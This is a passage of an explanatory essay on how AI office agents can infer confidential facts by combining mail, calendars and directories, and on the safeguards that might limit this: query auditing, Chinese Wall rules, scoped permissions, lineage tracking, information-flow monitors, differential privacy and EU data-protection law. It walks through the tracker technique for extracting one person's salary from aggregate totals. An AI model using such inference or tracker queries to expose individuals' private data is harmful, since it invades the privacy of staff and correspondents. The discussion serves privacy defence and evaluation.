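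A test with equal numbers of members and non-members would hide this. In that test, 95 per cent of the people the same method flagged would be members, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the method classifies 95 per cent of the staff correctly, but a program that flags nobody would get 99.5 per cent right. A useful report gives sensitivity and specificity separately, along with how often a flag would be right given the proportion of members expected in a real office.

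For half the people it flags to be members, the method would need a specificity of about 99.5 per cent. For nine in ten to be members, it could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 2,000. A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same 95 per cent rates, it would leave about seven people flagged, 64 per cent of them correctly. But two checks on the same mailbox are rarely independent. For example, someone who shares an office with the project's leader may look like a member in the calendar, the mail log and the door records.

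The harm done by false names depends on how the list is used. If Dana wants to know whom to ask about a budget code, a list that is mostly wrong leads her to send a few unnecessary emails. If a manager is looking for whoever spoke to a journalist, about 50 innocent people may come under suspicion, and they may never hear of it or get a chance to explain. The test should therefore report the number of people wrongly named per thousand staff. It should also include firms with no secret project, where the method above would still produce about 50 names, all of them false.

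### Invented mail or real mail

With an invented firm, the tester knows the truth exactly and puts nobody's privacy at risk. The tester can also make a second version of the firm that differs only in the clues, which is impossible with a real firm. Zhang and colleagues made their tests more realistic by putting some of the invented records into 296 working Word, Excel and PDF files, which the agents had to open and read.

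Even when the files are realistic, invented mail often contains too little irrelevant material. In a real firm, the paused advertisement would be among hundreds of other notices, several of them just as odd but innocent. If a language model writes the mail, it may also plant clues in ways that a related model recognises. To check for this, the tester can ask people who do not know the secret to pick out the planted messages, and if they can do so easily, the test is too easy.

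Real mail solves that problem but raises one of consent. Dana can agree to a test on her mailbox, but not on behalf of the people who wrote to her. A consent form also can't list everything an agent might infer, because nobody knows that beforehand. Monteiro and colleagues used people's own chat histories, and their tool let each participant trace a conclusion back to the messages behind it. A workplace test could offer the same to everyone whose mail it uses, along with the right to withdraw. It would also need a rule, agreed in advance, about what happens if the agent discovers that somebody is ill.

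A firm could test agents on secrets it has since disclosed. Suppose it closed a department two years ago. With the consent of those involved, a tester could give an agent the mail from before the announcement and use the announcement as ground truth. The firm would also have to supply mail from periods when it closed nothing, because otherwise an agent that always predicts a closure would score well.

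Old mail again raises the risk of contamination, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Enron's mail has this problem, and mail about a closure that made the local news might too. Changing the names helps only if the story is hard to recognise. A better safeguard is to ask each question without any documents. An agent that then names the right department much more often than one time in eight is using something other than the mail. Invented firms are safe only until somebody publishes them, so the tester should keep some unpublished and generate new ones for each round.

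The two kinds of test work best together, because the invented firms can show which clue or permission changed the result, and a small set of real mail can show whether the result holds outside those firms. If accuracy falls from 0.80 on the invented mail to 0.30 on the real mail, the invented clues were probably too neat, and a firm that relied on the 0.80 would overestimate what its agent can work out.

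## Which limits on access prevent unwanted inference?

If a test shows that Dana's agent can work out which department will close, the obvious response is to let it read less. Statisticians met a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they wanted databases to give out totals and averages without revealing any individual's record. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, give the example of an engineering department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can subtract to find hers. This is the database inference problem, in which answers that look harmless can together reveal a record the database is supposed to protect.

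### Subtracting one payroll total from another

Suppose a payroll system gives salary totals only for groups of ten or more. Someone asks for the total for the 20 people in engineering and gets 1,000,000. They then ask for the total for engineers who did not join in 2019. Erik is the only engineer who joined that year, so this total covers the other 19 and comes to 880,000. Subtracting it from the first total shows that Erik earns 120,000, even though both groups were well above the minimum size.

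The system also needs a maximum group size. Otherwise the same person could ask for the total for all 100 employees and then for the 99 who aren't Erik. But Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that limits at both ends still do not protect individual records. A "tracker" is their name for a description that gets round the limits, such as "engineers who did not join in 2019".

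A more powerful version, the general tracker, works on everyone in the database. If the smallest permitted group is k people out of n, and the largest is n − k, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. Here that means between 20 and 80 members. For any person or small group C:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

Suppose T is the 40 people at Mill Street, who earn a total of 2,000,000, while the other 60 earn 3,000,000. A snoop wants George's salary and knows only that he is the one employee who joined in May 2021. The total for people who "joined in May 2021 or work at Mill Street" is still 2,000,000, because George works there. The total for people who "joined in May 2021 or don't work at Mill Street" is 3,045,000. The formula gives 2,000,000 + 3,045,000 − 2,000,000 − 3,000,000, so George earns 45,000. The snoop didn't need to know where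 George worked, and could use Mill Street again to find anyone else's salary.

No general tracker can exist if k is more than a quarter of n. But a payroll system that refused queries about any group smaller than 26 would be of little use. Denning and colleagues also warn that ruling out general trackers does not guarantee security. If Erik worked in a department of 40, for example, the original subtraction would still reveal his salary.

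### Checking each question against the earlier ones

InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* explains that a database can either refuse some questions and answer the rest exactly, or answer everything approximately. Query auditing is a careful way to refuse, in which a program records every answered question and rejects a new one if all the answers together would reveal somebody's value.

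For salary totals, each answer is an equation, and the program checks whether any combination of the equations isolates one salary. With n employees, each new question takes roughly n² steps, which is trivial for 100 people but about a trillion steps for a million.

Yes-or-no facts are harder to audit. If someone asks how many of ten colleagues are looking for another job and the answer is zero, that one answer reveals the status of all ten. In the worst case, the program has to consider every combination of yes and no that fits the answers so far. The number of possible combinations doubles with each person and exceeds a billion for 30 people. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

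A refusal can also reveal information, as the university lecture *Query Auditing* points out. Suppose someone knows that three people earn 150,000 in total and asks for the highest salary. If the highest is more than 50,000, the answer doesn't show who earns it. If it is exactly 50,000, all three must earn that amount. A program that refuses only when the true answer would expose somebody will therefore refuse only in the second case, so its refusal reveals all three salaries.

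The remedy is for the program to decide whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier answers, without looking at the true answer to the new question. It then refuses to give the highest salary whatever the amount, so the refusal reveals nothing. However, it also refuses many questions that it could have answered safely. Dana's firm could do the same by having its agent decline to discuss the future of any department, not just repairs, but Dana would then get no help with plans for the other seven.

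Auditing also fails if people share answers. One employee could ask for the total for 20 people, another could ask for the total for 19 of them, and together they could subtract to find the remaining person's value. A program that audits everyone's questions together would prevent this, but then one person's harmless question could cause the program to refuse another's.

A more basic obstacle with an agent is that an auditing program would have to make the same inferences as the agent to prevent them. Salary totals can be written as equations, but no equation shows what follows from a paused job advertisement and a question about a lease.

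### When past access restricts future access

Financial firms have long used a different rule, which doesn't require anyone to work out which facts can be inferred from others. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes the rule for a market analyst, who must not advise one company while holding inside information about a competitor.

Chinese Wall policies group files by company and put competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. At first, an analyst may open any company's files. If she opens Oil Company A's, she may still open a bank's, because the two companies do not compete, but the system will deny her access to Oil Company B's. A colleague who started with Oil Company B would be denied access to Oil Company A's, so the system has to record which companies' files each analyst has opened.

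Another rule restricts writing, so that the analyst can't copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read them. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that in the original model a user can write to only one object, and only at an early stage. That would severely limit an office agent, which usually reads several sources before it writes anything.

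In Dana's firm, the clues about the closure could form a conflict class. The table shows how many departments would still fit if the agent could combine only some of the clues with the staff directory.

| Clues the agent may combine | Departments that fit |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Three or four |
| Advertisement and lease question | Testing, repairs |
| Advertisement and eleven meetings | Repairs |
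| Lease question and eleven meetings | Repairs |

A wall between the meetings and the other two clues would prevent most of the unwanted inference. But the firm could build it only if somebody had already noticed that these items point to repairs, and anyone who saw the list of forbidden combinations could learn a lot from it. Brewer and Nash let analysts compare disguised information about several companies, and set this problem aside by assuming that nobody can infer which company the information came from.

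They insist that the wall apply to the person and not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open Oil Company A's files with one program and Oil Company B's with another. For Dana, her access history would have to follow her across new chats, other assistants, and any agents to which her own agent hands part of a task. The wall would also limit how much her agent could help. She looks after the buildings and books the rooms, so an agent that had to choose between the lease and the calendars could do only half of her work.

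### Why limiting each tool is not enough

Most office systems grant access without regard to what a user has already read. They rely on least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that applying this principle to each tool separately leaves the combination of tools unrestricted. This is the case with Dana's mail, calendars and directory.

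Surapani and colleagues used 89 sources to rate ten kinds of safeguard against seven requirements. One requirement is to limit what an agent can learn by combining sources, and it was the only one for which no safeguard got more than a "partial" rating. Information-flow control and signed records of an action's history each got "partial". The other eight, including role-based permissions and sandboxes, got "none". Two of the researchers made these judgements, and "none" means only that their sources described nothing suitable. However, Tallam (2026) calls the problem unsolved in general in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

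*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an agent's authority into rights to read data, make inferences, use tools and take actions. Dana's firm would like to withhold the right to make inferences, but a mail server can enforce only the right to read.

### Narrower scopes, shorter memories and separate contexts

A firm can still make an inference harder by removing some of the evidence. All three clues depend on the staff directory, so an agent without it could not use them unless it found the same facts in old rotas or email signatures. But Dana's agent would also lose its quickest way to find out whom to ask. Closing a few mailboxes would interfere less with the agent's work, but it would also do less to prevent the inference, because other people hold copies of the same messages.

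Limiting the dates an agent can read can keep it from seeing related clues together. Suppose the notice about the advertisement is dated 5 January, the question about the lease is dated 14 January, and the meetings fall in the week of 26 January. An agent that can read only the past seven days of mail and the current week's calendar will never see two of the clues at once. The same limit also prevents it from telling Dana what the landlord agreed to last year.

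Off-the-shelf permissions are often too coarse to prevent unwanted inference. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical permission, such as "files.read", does not specify which documents the agent needs or expire when the task is done. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an operation needs them. This avoids a lot of unnecessary access, but people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking.

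Narrow scopes can also fail unnoticed. Tallam describes a business AI platform on which a user's session sometimes failed to attach to its workspace. When this happened, the software silently continued with wider access instead of stopping. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail in such cases.

A seven-day limit on mail achieves little if the agent keeps notes for longer. On 5 January it could note that a technician's job is on hold, then connect this with the meetings three weeks later. Memory expiry prevents that, as long as the notes are deleted before the next clue arrives. It does not delete anything the agent has already written into an email or document, and it makes Dana explain long-running work repeatedly. A fixed expiry date is also a rough guide to when the agent no longer needs a note. Deleting notes at the end of each task would be more precise, but an always-on agent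 may never finish one.

Separate contexts make some of this forgetting unnecessary. One copy of the agent could handle the lease and another the room bookings, with no shared memory. Neither copy could connect the lease question with the meetings, even if it kept its notes for years. But Dana sees the answers from both, and so would any agent that coordinated them. Patil and colleagues' questioner reached harmful conclusions by combining answers from agents that held different data. Separation also blocks useful connections. Dana would get no warning that the deadline for giving notice on the lease falls before the directors next meet, because one copy would have the deadline and the other the meeting date.

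### Recording where a result came from

If the firm can't prevent every inference, it may still be able to control who receives the results. To do this, it needs a record of the data behind each result, known as the result's lineage.

In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, Sangaraju and Vissa (2026) imagine a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 valuable customers. The list contains no incomes, so a shared memory that checks only its content would give it to the marketing agent, which isn't allowed to see incomes. Their system stores each result with the database columns that went into it, and releases the result only if the requester may read every sensitive column involved. Otherwise, the requester has to do a fresh calculation from data it is allowed to use.

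In simulations without this check, the leak rate was 18.8 per cent with one set of tables and 25.5 per cent with another. With the check it was zero, which follows from the rule as long as the lineage is complete. The check also reduced the share of requests that agents could answer from memory, from 96 per cent to about 82 per cent.

The completeness condition matters because data can leak when the system records too few of the columns. When it recorded half of them, the leak rates for the two sets of tables were 16.3 and 10.3 per cent. One set stopped leaking when the system recorded 75 per cent of the columns, and the other needed 90 per cent. Software can extract most of the columns from the text of a database query, although Sangaraju and Vissa say it may miss some behind saved views and stored procedures. Listing all the emails that influenced a sentence from a language model is much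 harder.

They also list threats that their system leaves open. The examples in the table are invented.

| Threat | Example | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
| A figure hides its source | A "reliability score" that someone calculated from sick leave | Manual review of how people build such figures |
| Several retrievals together reveal a secret | Salary totals for 20 people and then for 19 | Differential privacy |
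| Insiders | An administrator opens the memory store directly | Trusted infrastructure and audit logs |
| Different measures are informative together | A team's wage bill and its pay scales | Usage audits and differential privacy |
| Collusion | Two managers compare results that each was allowed to see | Usage audits and differential privacy |

Sangaraju and Vissa regard the hidden source as the most important gap in practice. Dana's firm has a simpler gap. Dana is allowed to read every item that points to repairs, so even a system that tracked lineage perfectly would let the agent tell her its conclusion. The system would, however, stop the agent from telling a colleague who cannot open the lease thread.

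### Following information through the agent

Information-flow control extends this idea from stored results to everything an agent does. Each piece of data has a label, anything derived from it inherits the label, and rules determine where labelled data may go. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A system that checks each step separately may allow both steps, but one that tracks the data can block the email.

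Suppose Dana, Ann and Bilal are allowed to see the lease thread, and Dana, Ann and Chloe are allowed to see the meetings. A note based on both could go only to Dana or Ann, who are allowed to see both sources. This limit protects against improper disclosure even if nobody has thought about closures. It does not stop the agent from drawing the conclusion or from telling Dana or Ann.

Information-flow control might also catch an agent that acts on what it has inferred without stating it. If the agent opens the lease thread and then books seven training days instead of eight, the booking contains no confidential words, so a system that looks only for copied text would miss it. A stricter system could block the booking by labeling everything the agent does after opening the thread, but it would also block a lunch invitation to all staff. A more selective system has to determine which sources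 influenced which action, and Surapani and colleagues say that following labels through summaries and memories is still an open problem.

Even so, such systems can make agents follow written rules. Tallam cites a monitor that tracks how messages and tool results depend on one another and raised agents' compliance with policies from 48 to 93 per cent. Somebody would still have to write a policy for the closure. The same is true of an instruction in the agent's prompt, which nothing outside the model enforces.

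### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Dwork proposed after proving that no useful database can prevent every inference, doesn't require anyone to list dangerous combinations. It compares two databases, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A method M for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers S:

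probability that M(D) falls in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) falls in S

A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so including one person's data can at most double the probability of any answer.

The payroll system could achieve this by adding random noise to each total. The noise must be on the scale of the largest salary the system counts, divided by ε. If the system treats any salary above 200,000 as 200,000, and ε is 1, each total will be wrong by 200,000 on average. Someone who subtracts the total for 19 people from the total for 20 will then usually be wrong by more than Erik's salary. An error of 200,000 would make a total for 20 people useless, but it is only 0.2 per cent of the total for 2,000 people who earn 100 million between them, so the method suits statistics about large groups.

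Each further answer weakens the guarantee. Two totals with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit from a factor of about 2.7 to about 7.4. Eventually the system must stop answering or provide much weaker protection. But the combined limit holds whatever else the snoop knows, which is a great advantage over auditing.

Differential privacy does not suit an agent that has to act on one person's mail. Suppose Farah has written that she will be in hospital on Tuesday, and the agent uses her email to take her off the rota 90 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.69, the agent must also take her off at least 45 per cent of the time when she has sent no such email, which makes it too unreliable for planning a rota.

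It also gives little protection to a secret that shows up in many people's data. The meetings about repairs involve eleven people, so a limit of 2 for one person becomes 2¹¹, or 2,048, for all eleven together.

### Purposes and inferences in European law

Data protection law can restrict what a company does with an inference even if no technical limit prevents the inference. Under the purpose limitation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not later use it for incompatible ones. Dana's firm keeps calendars so that people can arrange meetings. An agent that uses them to book a room stays within that purpose, but one that uses them to predict who will resign probably does not. It is harder to tell whether a use is compatible if the stated purpose is as broad as "helping Dana with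 her work". Purpose limitation works mostly after the fact, because it gives a regulator grounds to act but does not stop a model from making the inference.

These rules apply to an inference only if it is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam answers. On that reasoning, an agent's note that George is probably looking for another job is personal data about George, even if it is wrong. George could generally ask to see the note and have it corrected.

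A company might reply by citing *YS* (2014), where the same court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, though the facts about the applicant in it were. That is a better argument for protecting the agent's reasoning than its conclusion about George. The forecast that the repairs department will close is harder to classify because it is mainly about the firm, but in a department of eleven it also concerns each person's job.

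The law gives some inferences extra protection. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can deduce the official's orientation from the name. Likewise, a list of Farah's Tuesday absences might count as health data if someone could infer her treatment from it.

Dana's consent does not cover the people who write to her, so the firm needs another legal basis for using their data. It will often rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against theirs. For health data, it needs a further justification. It must also tell them how it uses their data, with some exceptions.

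Spain's data protection authority issued guidelines on AI agents on 18 February 2026. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this was the first such detailed guidance from a European authority. The guidelines cover risks including poor management of access to users' data.

On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of several global technology companies, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that people who write to someone who uses an agent are "likely to have no knowledge" of the agent. Several unnamed companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it.

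This protects correspondents, because a model trained on their messages might reveal something from them to strangers. But the statement covers only training, and the regulator says it is still assessing other issues with agents. A company could keep its commitment and still offer an agent that reads Farah's email, infers what is wrong with her and remembers it.
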